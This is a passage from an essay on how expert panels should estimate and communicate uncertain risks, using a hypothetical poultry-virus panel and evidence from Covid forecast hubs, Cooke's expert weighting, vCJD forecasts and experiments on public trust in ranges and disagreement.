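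Even Narayanan and Kapoor cannot avoid having a threshold. When Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit at about 0.015%. Their example does show how little people may communicate by giving a number, because Khan found 15% reassuring and others found it alarming.

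Those who favor giving no number try to avoid the need for one by recommending policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Testing farm workers for the poultry virus might be such a policy, because it would also detect other diseases. The minister could approve it without knowing the probability. Englander replies that governments should also check whether their policies would be good enough if the risk were high. Testing would not protect many people if the virus started to spread, so the minister still has to decide about the vaccine.

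Declining to give a probability may also send a decision-maker to worse advisers. Kent writes that when analysts said they could not estimate something, officials asked what the analysts were being paid for or threatened to go to people who knew far less. A panel that gives no probability should expect the same reaction, and it will be in a stronger position if it can offer something else.

### Between a probability and silence

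The panel could give just an order of magnitude. If it wrote that the probability was "around 1%, give or take a factor of three", the minister would know the risk was below her threshold of 5%. Kent's first list had eleven levels of probability, and he cut it to five because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. But this approach works only if the members agree to within a factor of ten or so, and the five experts on the poultry virus do not.

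Experts need less agreement to set only an upper or lower limit. In 2008 a group led by the glaciologist Tad Pfeffer asked how fast the glaciers of Greenland and Antarctica would have to flow to produce a given rise in sea level. RealClimate (2008) described the study as the first real attempt to assess the limits of this kind of ice loss. The group concluded that a rise of more than about 2 m by 2100 was physically untenable. It did not have to predict how fast the ice would actually flow to set this limit. Readers may, however, mistake the upper limit for a forecast.

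People who want more precautions sometimes use a lower limit in the same way. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. A reader who accepts this does not have to choose between 1% and 30%, but she still has to reject 0.01%, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that she has no better basis for rejecting it than for making that choice. Pfeffer's limit came from the physics of glaciers, and nothing similar exists for AI.

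Scenarios do not need probabilities. British planners use a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible case that hospitals and councils should be ready for, not a forecast. The IPCC's three possibilities for ice flow were also scenarios. But readers tend to treat a scenario as a prediction, especially if someone copies it without its warning. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide nuclear material it did not yet have among weapons it had not yet built. The analysts printed a message in red across the tables telling readers not to use them without the cautions in the text. If the IPCC had printed "ice flow could add 20 cm or more" inside the sea-level table, journalists would have been less likely to miss it.

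Finally, a panel can name the evidence it would need before it could give a number. The IPCC did this in 2007 when its list of key uncertainties included the lack of models for some processes that could cause rapid ice loss. Governments could then decide whether to pay for such models. For the poultry virus, the panel might ask the minister to test 300 people who live with infected farm workers. If none had caught it, the panel could be 95% confident that the virus infects fewer than about 1 in 100 household contacts. This would not be the probability of a pandemic, but the experts could use it when arguing about that probability.

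## Whether combining estimates helps when data are sparse and models differ

Until those household tests come back, the minister has only the five experts' answers. If the secretariat combines them, the combined answer may or may not be closer to the truth than that of whichever expert she happens to trust.

Averaging helps when some estimates are too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. Suppose a hospital will admit 1,000 patients next month, and three modellers forecast 800, 1,100 and 1,400. They miss by 233 on average, but the average of their forecasts is 1,100, which misses by only 100. If they had forecast 1,100, 1,200 and 1,400, they would again have missed by 233 on average, but the average of their forecasts would have missed by 233 too, because all three were too high.

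### How shared errors limit the gain

Statisticians measure how far errors go in the same direction by their correlation, *r*. It is 0 if one expert's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if the experts always make the same error. Suppose *n* experts are equally good, so that each one's error has the same variance, *s*² (the average squared error), and every pair has the same correlation. Then:

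variance of the average's error = *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

The formula comes from adding up the *n* errors. Their sum has a variance of *n* × *s*² from the individual errors, plus *n* × (*n* − 1) × *r* × *s*² from the errors that pairs of experts share. Dividing by *n*² gives the formula. As the panel grows, the part divided by *n* shrinks towards zero, leaving a variance of *r* × *s*².

The typical error is the square root of the variance. The table shows how much smaller it is for the average than for a single expert.

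| Number of experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 19% | 11% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% | 18% |
| 20 | 78% | 42% | 21% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 45% | 23% |

If *r* is 0.6, a panel of any size is worth less than two independent experts.

Experts may make the same errors because their models rely on the same faulty test results, or because they trained in the same methods and tend to leave out the same things. Modellers may also all assume that the public will go on behaving as it did last month. A panel can list such shared assumptions, but it can calculate *r* only from past errors, which don't exist for a new danger.

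Agreement among similar models is also weak evidence that they are right. Suppose three models each correctly show whether an epidemic is growing four times out of five. A minister who starts with even odds sees that all three show growth. If the models err independently, each result multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds of growth are 64 to 1 (98%). If they always err together, the second and third results add nothing, and the odds are 4 to 1 (80%). *Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data* describes a simple way to calculate R whose results matched SPI-M-O's published ranges. But nobody can measure R directly, so the paper says the simple and detailed models may be "similarly wrong".

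### The Covid-19 forecast hubs

Forecasts of deaths are easier to check because the outcome is known within weeks. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up a forecast hub. Any team could submit weekly forecasts in a standard format, and the hub combined them into an ensemble forecast. By May 2022 it had collected predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

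Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of deaths up to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. They compared 28 models, including an ensemble and a baseline that predicted deaths would stay at their latest level. Their score penalises forecasts for wide ranges and for outcomes that fall outside those ranges. The ensemble did best, with 39% less error than the baseline. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline.

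The best individual model was almost as accurate as the ensemble, with 37% less error than the baseline, but nobody knew in advance which model that would be. Although the ensemble gave the best forecast less often than any other model, it was the only one that ranked in the better half more than three quarters of the time. This consistency is its main benefit for a health department that has to choose one forecast before the deaths occur.

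A European hub produced similar results. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) reports on 48 models covering 32 countries in the year from March 2021. The ensemble scored better than 83% of individual models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths. The pooling rule made a large difference. For deaths one week ahead, the median of the forecasts had 39% less error than a baseline, while the mean had 81% more, because a few extreme forecasts can distort a mean. Giving more weight to models with better past scores did not consistently improve the ensemble.

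An ensemble is not always the best forecast. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* collected forecasts of cases and deaths from 13 teams in late 2020. Ensembles of these forecasts had good ranges but did not clearly beat the individual models. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* mentions a West Nile virus forecasting contest in which the historical average beat the ensemble and most of the models in it.

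A panel does not need dozens of models. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of smaller ensembles from the European forecasts. They found that most of the improvement came with the first three or four models, and they recommend using about four to six. The formula gives a similar pattern. If *r* is 0.6, combining four experts' estimates achieves nearly three quarters of the reduction in error that combining an unlimited number would.

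Becker and colleagues also found that ensembles mixing different types of model did no better than ensembles of one type. This is harder to explain with the theory, because more varied models should make more varied errors. Model type may have been the wrong thing to vary, since a statistical model and a mechanistic one may still rely on the same case counts. Their sample also had no near-identical models, so they could not test whether adding a copy makes an ensemble worse.

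### Failures at turning points

The ensembles did worst when the epidemic changed direction. Cramer and colleagues found that the American models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in Florida and North Dakota, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained less than 80% of the outcomes. When the trend turns, models that extend it are all wrong in the same direction, so averaging them cannot correct the error.

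Cases were harder to forecast than deaths because rising cases give warning of rising deaths, but there is no equally good early sign that cases will rise. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that the CDC stopped publishing the hub's case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures. In the last set of forecasts, the ensemble's 95% range missed the actual case numbers in most places at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead. The Omicron variant was spreading, so forecasts based on the previous month were of little use.

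Teams in another American project, the Scenario Modeling Hub, made projections three months to a year ahead for several scenarios, such as high or low uptake of vaccines. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* finds that new variants overturned the scenarios' assumptions in 7 of the 14 published rounds. Even in the weeks when the assumptions roughly held, the ensemble's 95% ranges for cases contained 79% of the outcomes, compared with 40% for the typical single model.

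American flu forecasts had a milder version of the same problem, as *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* shows.

| Ensemble forecast in the United States | Outcomes inside its 95% ranges |
|---|---|
| Covid deaths, one to four weeks ahead, 2020–21 | 90% |
| Flu admissions, one week ahead, 2022–23 | 86% |
| Flu admissions, four weeks ahead, 2022–23 | 78% |
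| Covid cases, three months to a year ahead, 2021–22 | 79% |
| Covid cases, one week ahead, November 2020 | Under 50% |

Combining models therefore made the ranges more honest, but usually not honest enough.

In England, the government's modellers combined their projections of hospital admissions, bed occupancy and deaths by giving each model an equal share in a mixture. Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections*, checked the results from November 2021 to December 2022. No single model consistently beat the combination, and the models with the narrowest ranges for admissions contained the fewest outcomes. But all the models tended to project too many admissions, especially around the peaks, so the combination did too. None of them captured the rhythm of the epidemic, with a new wave roughly every ten weeks. (The modellers had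 designed them to look only four to six weeks ahead, and to show what would happen if policy stayed the same.)

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

All these ensembles gave equal weight to every model. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty well. Analysts used it during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and a study used it in 2018 with 20 ice-sheet specialists. Colson and Cooke explain how it works in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017).

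1. The analysts write test questions from the experts' own field. The experts do not know the answers, but the analysts do or soon will. A typical study has about ten.
2. For each test question and each real question, every expert gives a middle estimate and a 90% range.
3. The analysts calculate an accuracy score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.
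4. They calculate an information score, which is higher if the expert's ranges are narrower.
5. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a chosen threshold get no weight at all.

If two of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, her accuracy score is roughly 0.26, because a perfect expert would miss two or more about 26% of the time. If seven fall outside, it is roughly 0.00001. The full calculation also checks whether too many true values are above or below her middle estimates. Multiplying the accuracy and information scores prevents an expert from getting a large weight just by giving enormous ranges, or tiny ones that miss. Accuracy affects the weights most, because accuracy scores vary far more than information scores. In 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

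The real questions rarely get answers in time, so researchers set the weights with 80% of the test questions, score the weighted combination on the rest, and repeat this for every possible split. Colson and Cooke found that the weighted combination had a higher combined score than an equal-weight combination in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and the weighted combination scored higher in 42.

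It won by giving narrower ranges. On the hidden questions, its average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfect assessor would average 0.5. Cooke and his colleagues consider this a small loss for a large gain in information. A panel that wants to know what next month will probably be like might agree, but one worried about extremes might prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

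Other researchers have been less convinced. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue of hidden test questions, removed one question at a time and found that Cooke's weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng later repeated this on up to 40 studies and found that the weights did less well on questions not used to set them. Cooke co-wrote both favourable comparisons, and their result depends on an index that multiplies accuracy by information, as his weights do.

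His best reply is a test of whether experts differ in skill. If the differences in their scores were due to luck, shuffling the answers among the members of each panel would leave the spread of scores about the same. Cooke and colleagues did this and found odds of about a million to one or longer against chance explaining the original differences.

They also compared ways of getting a single best estimate. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but when the analysts pooled their whole distributions, with or without weights, the median was close to 200. Across all the studies, pooling whole distributions with equal weights typically reduced the error by just under a third compared with averaging the middle estimates. Using Cooke's weights reduced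 the remaining error by only about 12%. A panel without time to write test questions can therefore get most of the benefit by asking every expert for a range.

The secretariat still has to combine the ranges correctly. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. A mixture that gives each expert's distribution half the weight keeps both possibilities. The European hub averaged its models' ranges point by point and did well, probably because the models were forecasting the same few weeks from similar data. For the Scenario Modeling Hub's longer projections, where the models were more like rival theories, a mixture that left out the most extreme values did better.

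Results from the hubs and Cooke's panels also differed on whether weighting helps. One likely reason is that Cooke's experts varied enormously in skill, so identifying the good ones could improve the combined estimate a lot. Becker and colleagues suggest another reason: the models' relative performance kept changing with the epidemic, so a model's score one month was a poor guide to its accuracy the next.

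### Variant CJD

The hubs had new deaths to learn from every week, but the British epidemiologists who had to forecast variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) in the 1990s had few. vCJD is a fatal brain disease that people could catch by eating beef from cattle with mad cow disease. Much of the population had eaten such beef, and nobody knew how long the disease took to appear.

In 2000 Azra Ghani and her colleagues reported in *Nature* that the deaths from variant CJD so far were consistent with an eventual total of 63 to 136,000 cases. They counted only people with the genetic type that all the known patients shared. The range was so wide because no one knew how long the disease took to appear after infection. If it usually took about ten years or less, the epidemic would be small, because most of those infected were already ill or dead, but if it usually took fifty years, most of the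 deaths in a very large epidemic were still to come.

The epidemic turned out to be small. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* counts 178 British cases, with a peak around 2000 and none since a death in 2016. That total is near the bottom of the modellers' range. The modellers did not recommend a single figure, and a panel that insisted on one would probably have been badly wrong. The midpoint of the range is about 68,000, which is 380 times the number of cases so far. The geometric mean of the two ends is about 2,900, which is still 16 times that number.

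More modelling teams would not have helped much, because they would all have relied on the same few deaths, and none would have known the incubation period. In the formula, *r* was close to 1. The range narrowed over time because each year without a surge made the largest epidemics less likely.

Direct evidence took a long time to settle the matter. Researchers tested stored tonsils and appendixes for signs of infection, and *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population* reports results ranging from none to about 1 in 2,000. At the higher rate, about 30,000 people in a population of 60 million would be infected. Most of them may never become ill, and *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* suggests the disease may not pass easily from cattle to humans.

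As late as 2010, forecasts depended on what the modellers assumed about these silent infections. Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, expected further cases from blood transfusions and among people with other genetic types. They put the peak at about 11 cases a year, with a 95% range from 1 to 65. Annual cases have stayed far below 11 since 2016, but they also allowed for a very long tail, so a few years with few cases do not prove them wrong.

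### Events with no record

A panel that estimates the chance of a pandemic, or of some harm that has never occurred, cannot score its members on similar events before the government has to act. One benefit of averaging does not depend on a record, however. Whatever happens, the mean of several different probabilities gets a better Brier score than the experts get on average. For the poultry virus, where lower scores are better:

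| | If the virus does not spread | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five experts' scores | 0.034 | 0.822 |
| Score of the mean (10.6%) | 0.011 | 0.799 |
| Score of the median (2%) | 0.0004 | 0.960 |

The mean beats the average expert by 0.023 whether or not the virus spreads. The minister should therefore expect to do better with the mean than by picking an expert at random, though this does not show that 10.6% is close to the truth. The median does very well if the virus does not spread, but worse than the average expert if it does.

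The hubs' preference for the median is therefore a poor guide to combining estimates of a rare danger. When models forecast next week's deaths, an extreme forecast is usually a mistake, so the median, which ignores it, scores well over thousands of forecasts. With a rare danger, the extreme estimate may be the best one, but nobody can score the estimates in time to find out.

The warning about narrow ranges also applies to new dangers, probably with more force. The ensembles' ranges missed the actual outcome too often even for a disease with weekly data and frequent chances to correct the models. A panel facing an unprecedented event should assume that its combined range is also too narrow, though it cannot calculate by how much. The vCJD range contained the actual outcome because the modellers let the incubation period vary over everything the data allowed, even though this made the range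 embarrassingly wide.

Test questions are worth asking, but they measure only part of what the panel needs to know. The panel could ask the experts on the poultry virus to estimate next month's flu admissions or the number of infected farms, then give less weight to those whose ranges are far too narrow. But the answers would not show who is right about whether a virus will become able to spread between people. Forecasters of AI risk, too, can be tested only on questions other than the main one.

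Dependence between the experts is the easiest problem to overlook because it looks like agreement. Suppose all five assume that doctors would notice a cluster of human cases. If they are wrong, all five estimates could be too low, and so could any average of them. Adding a sixth expert who makes the same assumption would not help. It would be more useful to ask one of the five to re-estimate the probability assuming that doctors have already missed a cluster.

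## How readers respond to ranges and to open disagreement

A panel may hesitate to publish a wide range or an unresolved dispute because it expects readers to trust it less. Psychologists have tested this expectation in dozens of experiments. They usually show each group of people a version of the same news item with a different statement of uncertainty, then compare the groups' answers.

### Ranges and vague warnings

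*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain. In the first, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third saw the estimate and a sentence saying that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

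Researchers usually report such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose you pick one person at random from each group. If *d* is 0, each is equally likely to be the more trusting. If *d* is 0.15, the person from the more trusting group has a 54% chance of being so, and if *d* is 0.55, a 65% chance. Van der Bles and her colleagues pooled their four experiments and got these results:

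| Change compared with stating no uncertainty | Estimate with a range | Estimate that "could be higher or lower" |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range reduced trust in the source almost not at all, while the vague sentence somewhat reduced trust in both the source and the number. The researchers suspect that a precise range makes an admission of uncertainty look less like incompetence, but they did not test this explanation. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because a reader who had assumed officials could count the unemployed exactly should trust the figure less when she learns that they can't.

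The third experiment compared seven ways of telling 1,200 people that a fall in unemployment of 116,000 was uncertain. Giving the figure as "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not significantly reduce trust in it. Printing only the range reduced trust, with a *d* of about 0.35, which counts against SPI-M-O's practice of publishing R as a range with no central estimate. Writing "an estimated 116,000" did not reduce trust, but readers did not notice that the number was uncertain.

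Readers also paid little attention to how wide a range was. In the second experiment, the widest range was four times as wide as the narrowest, yet people thought the number was about equally uncertain either way. Someone who reads that the probability of a pandemic is between 1% and 10% may notice that the panel is unsure without noticing how unsure. The panel could add that the top of the range is ten times the bottom.

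In a field experiment on 15 October 2019, the BBC News website randomly showed visitors one of three versions of a story about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Those who read that the rate was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians no less than other readers did. Respondents had chosen to click on a link to the survey, and almost three quarters were men. The purely verbal version said only "an estimated 3.9%", so the field experiment did not retest the vague sentence that had reduced trust online.

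Similar results have come from other countries. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a study of Covid-19 statistics with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the statistics but not in their source, while a vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in both. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. This also suggests that a panel will not gain trust straight away by being candid about uncertainty.

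These findings are reassuring for a panel that wants to publish a range, but van der Bles and her colleagues tested reactions to uncertainty about present facts, such as how many people have jobs. They warn that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to accept. In their widest range, the highest number was about 13 times the lowest, whereas the highest estimate for the poultry virus is 400 times the lowest.

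Reporting uncertainty can affect what people plan to do as well as their trust. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes parallel trials in Norway and the United States, in which people read about evidence that wearing glasses protects against Covid-19. Showing the margin of error made one Norwegian version seem less trustworthy, but had no significant effect in the American trial. Reporting uncertainty also made people less likely to say they would wear glasses if cases surged. Someone who is less sure that glasses work has less reason to wear them, though a health department might still count this result as a failure.

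### One unsure source or two that disagree

Readers may react differently to the same numbers depending on whether a panel presents them as a range or as a disagreement. A panel that writes "between 30% and 70%" is stating its own uncertainty, while one that writes that one expert says 30% and another says 70% is reporting a conflict.

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications with 68 experiments and almost 39,000 participants, and sorts the experiments by the kind of uncertainty people read about. Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility or weaker belief in the message, came from disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence. Seventeen publications found such effects, and Gustafson and Rice report none in which disagreement had a positive effect overall. They also report that ranges and probabilities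 had either positive effects or no effect.

Their own summary table contains an exception to each pattern. In a 1995 study of chemical hazards, ranges made people trust the source more but think it less expert. In a 2006 study of electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's opinion of the state of scientific knowledge. Counting significant results is also a problem because many of the experiments were small, and a small experiment can easily miss a small effect.

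In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) instead averaged effect sizes from 43 articles. Disagreement made attitudes to the message slightly worse (*d* = −0.12), and so did technical uncertainty, the category that includes ranges (*d* = −0.15). Neither had a reliable effect on credibility. These results make the two look much more alike. However, the figure for technical uncertainty comes from only three results, and the category also includes vague statements that a number could be higher or lower, which caused most of the negative effects in van der Bles's experiments.

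*The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested both ranges and disagreement in one experiment with 2,247 Americans. Disagreement had some negative effects for climate change, but none for the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. Ranges had no significant effect for any of the topics. The harm from showing disagreement may therefore depend on whether people already argue about the subject.

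The psychologist Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people prefer ambiguous information to conflicting information, and he and his colleagues have since tried to explain why. *Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, 100 people in Britain and the United States imagined four decisions, such as whether to buy a new medicine. Some read that two online bloggers both estimated that the medicine helped 30% to 70% of patients, while others read that one blogger estimated 30% and the other 70%. Those who saw conflicting estimates found the bloggers less credible and had weaker preferences between the options. The second experiment suggested that conflict weakens preferences by making the sources seem less credible and the outcome more uncertain. In the third, the researchers made up for the lost credibility, and conflict then weakened preferences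 less.

It is partly sensible for readers to trust sources less when those sources disagree. If one blogger says that a medicine helps 30% of patients and another says 70%, at least one of them is wrong. But two experts can reason carefully from the same evidence and still reach different probabilities for a pandemic. Readers may not make this distinction unless the panel explains it. A scientific panel also has more authority than two bloggers, so it may lose less credibility when its members disagree.

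These findings favour a range over a list of estimates if trust is all that matters. But a range can hide a split that the minister needs to know about, such as the one over whether pigs can catch the poultry virus. A panel could report the split and the reason for it in one joint document: "We disagree about the probability because we disagree about pigs." The reason may matter to readers. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which people with less education were more likely to blame scientific disagreement on incompetence, while people with more education tended to blame complexity, chance or bias.

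### Which dissenters readers listen to

Van Antwerpen and her colleagues tested whether readers consider who is disagreeing. Each participant read 16 news items of about 50 words on uncontroversial subjects, such as how high a bird flies on moonlit nights. In every item, one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. The researchers varied whether the second scientist worked in the relevant field and whether he or she had a vested interest, for example a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. Participants then rated their trust in the first scientist from 0 to 10.

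| Participants | Trust when the critic works in the same field | Trust when the critic works in another field | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 Australian students | 5.83 | 6.54 | 0.39 |
| 110 people online, of 22 nationalities | 6.03 | 6.55 | 0.26 |
| 105 Australians online | 6.55 | 7.05 | 0.27 |

A qualified critic reduced trust in the first scientist more than an unqualified one did, as he should, but only among people who scored well on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning. A vested interest mattered less. The students trusted the first scientist slightly more when the critic had a vested interest (*d* = 0.15), but the other two groups showed no significant difference. The third group trusted a critic with a vested interest less, by about one point out of ten, but did not trust the scientist he had criticised any more.

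A panel therefore can't assume that naming a biased dissenter's employer will lead readers to discount him. The panel should consider his interests before deciding whether to include his estimate. Every item in these experiments contained a disagreement, so they don't show how much readers would have trusted the first scientist without one.

Telling readers how many experts hold each view may not be enough to prevent false balance. In a 2016 experiment that Gustafson and Rice include in their review, the psychologist Derek Koehler gave people a full count of economists' opinions on several questions. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side saw less agreement among the experts than those who read only the count. A panel that prints one paragraph for the majority and one for a lone dissenter could have the same effect on readers.

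Gustafson and Rice describe a study in which people read that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed on an environmental policy. Greater agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who distrusted them, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion.

### What readers understand

Readers who trust a panel can still misunderstand it. In a 2014 study, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. People's answers were too close to the middle of the scale. They took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, to mean well below that, and "very unlikely", which it defines as at most 10%, to mean more than 10%.

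The IPCC publishes definitions of terms such as "very likely", but readers have to look them up and remember them. Budescu's team found that putting the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers' answers closer to the IPCC's definitions and to each other, although many were still outside the defined range.

People can also interpret numerical ranges differently. In 2017 the psychologist Nathan Dieckmann and his colleagues gave people ranges about climate change and gun laws without saying which values were most likely. People tended to assume that the likeliest values were those that suited their political outlook. Similarly, a farmer who does not want his poultry destroyed could read "1% to 10%" as "probably 1%", while a worried parent could read it as "probably 10%".

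Dieckmann's team found that the bias was smaller when they made the correct interpretation clear. This is another reason to publish a central estimate with the range. For the poultry virus, the panel would have to agree on what the range means before explaining it to others.

Van der Bles and her colleagues looked for a similar bias and found little. In their fourth experiment, a nationally representative sample of 1,050 people read about migration from the European Union. Those who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but adding a range affected them no differently from anyone else. The two results are compatible because Dieckmann asked what people thought the range meant, while van der Bles asked whether they trusted it. Someone can trust the source of a range and still assume that the true value is at the end they prefer.

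The effect of stated uncertainty on trust may depend on people's prior beliefs. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected stated uncertainty to reduce trust more among people whose beliefs the evidence supported, and the reverse among people whose beliefs it contradicted. Their results fitted this on both topics they tested. Someone who already fears the poultry virus may want a firm warning and be disappointed by the panel's doubts, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may find the panel more reasonable for admitting them. If such reactions cancel out, they could partly explain why the average effect on trust is so close to zero.

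### When a confident estimate turns out wrong

The comparison so far covers only readers' immediate reactions to the advice. A panel that sounds certain also takes a risk that appears only later, when it has to change its estimate because of new evidence.

In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) report five survey experiments on Covid-19 models with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in a projection could raise short-term support for policies based on it. If the projection was later reversed, some of that gain could disappear and trust in science could fall. Emphasising uncertainty also reduced trust in some contexts. Criticism of the models by Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism by Republican politicians.

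An official who needs people to stay at home this week therefore has a reason to sound certain, but two other experiments suggest that she may lose trust later if she does. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a commentary on this research, describes one of them, by Batteux and colleagues. Participants read a government representative's statement about how well Covid-19 vaccines worked, then learned that the vaccines worked less well than stated. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people whose first message had conveyed uncertainty. Stating the uncertainty had not necessarily reduced trust at the start.

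In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues gave 800 people a fictitious statement from a public health authority that a new vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle. Only some versions admitted uncertainty. When new evidence then overturned the statement, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty beforehand. The researchers used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), so the size of the effect may differ in the general population.

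These results favour stating uncertainty whenever a panel expects to revise its advice, as it usually should in the first weeks of an epidemic. They provide less evidence about publishing disagreement, because in both vaccine experiments a single authority expressed doubt about its own claim. Moore and MacKenzie's argument for minority reports implies that a panel could recover more easily from an error if it had already published the view that proved right. But disagreeing in public might instead reduce the panel's credibility from the start.

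If a panel forecasts a 10% chance of a pandemic and none follows, readers may wrongly think that the panel made a mistake. The absence of a pandemic doesn't disprove the forecast in the way that new evidence can disprove a statement like "there is no link". Replacing "10%" with "5% to 20%" would not prevent this misunderstanding. It might help to say in advance that there will probably be no pandemic, and that the government is paying for vaccine in case there is one.

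### One experiment and a long emergency

Most people in these studies read a short text and answered questions about it within minutes, whereas SPI-M-O published a new range for R every week during the pandemic. Readers might get used to ranges and stop holding them against the modellers, or a small loss of trust might grow with each bulletin. An experiment with a single message can't show which of these happens, and Gustafson and Rice excluded studies with several messages from their review.

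Kriner recognised that timing was a problem for his results, since he and Kreps had questioned people in May and June 2020. In PsyPost's *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models but not Republican criticism erodes public trust* (2020), he said it would be interesting to repeat the work after a few more months of the pandemic. He thought the science might have become more politicised since the survey.

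Repeated surveys can follow trust for longer than experiments can. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that trust in science rose sharply in Germany when the pandemic began, then fell somewhat between April and November 2020. *Trust in scientific institutions and experts during the first 2 years* covers Finland from April 2020 to March 2022, during which the national health institute and its parent ministry disagreed over restrictions. But a change in trust during such a dispute could also be due to rising deaths, fatigue with the restrictions or an unpopular minister, so surveys don't isolate the effect of the advice. Experiments can isolate that effect, but they don't reproduce the conditions of an emergency.

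The experiments also leave out the panel's reputation. Most of the studies that Dries and her colleagues combined in 2026 used fictitious communicators, but SAGE's readers already had opinions of its scientists and had seen politicians and newspapers argue about them. Participants also have to read the message, whereas most of the public will see only the part that other people repeat. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (2024) finds that uncertain messages spread less. A candid statement could therefore keep its readers' trust but reach fewer people than a confident one.

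*The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counts 68 different measures of uncertainty in 58 studies, which makes the existing experiments hard to compare. An advisory body could learn more by testing its own publications. The BBC experiment ran for about a day, but a health agency could run one for several months. It could randomly assign visitors to its website to see the same weekly estimate with or without a range, and ask them the same questions throughout, including what they thought the number meant and whether they trusted it.

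## What decision-makers do with a figure, a range or a dispute

Unlike most readers of a panel's estimate, a minister has to decide whether to spend money because of it, as well as whether to believe it. Suppose vaccine against the poultry virus costs £5 billion and would prevent a £100 billion loss if the virus began to spread efficiently between people. If she doesn't buy it, her expected loss (the average over many such gambles) is the probability of spread multiplied by £100 billion. At a probability of 5%, that equals the price of the vaccine, so her decision threshold is 5%.

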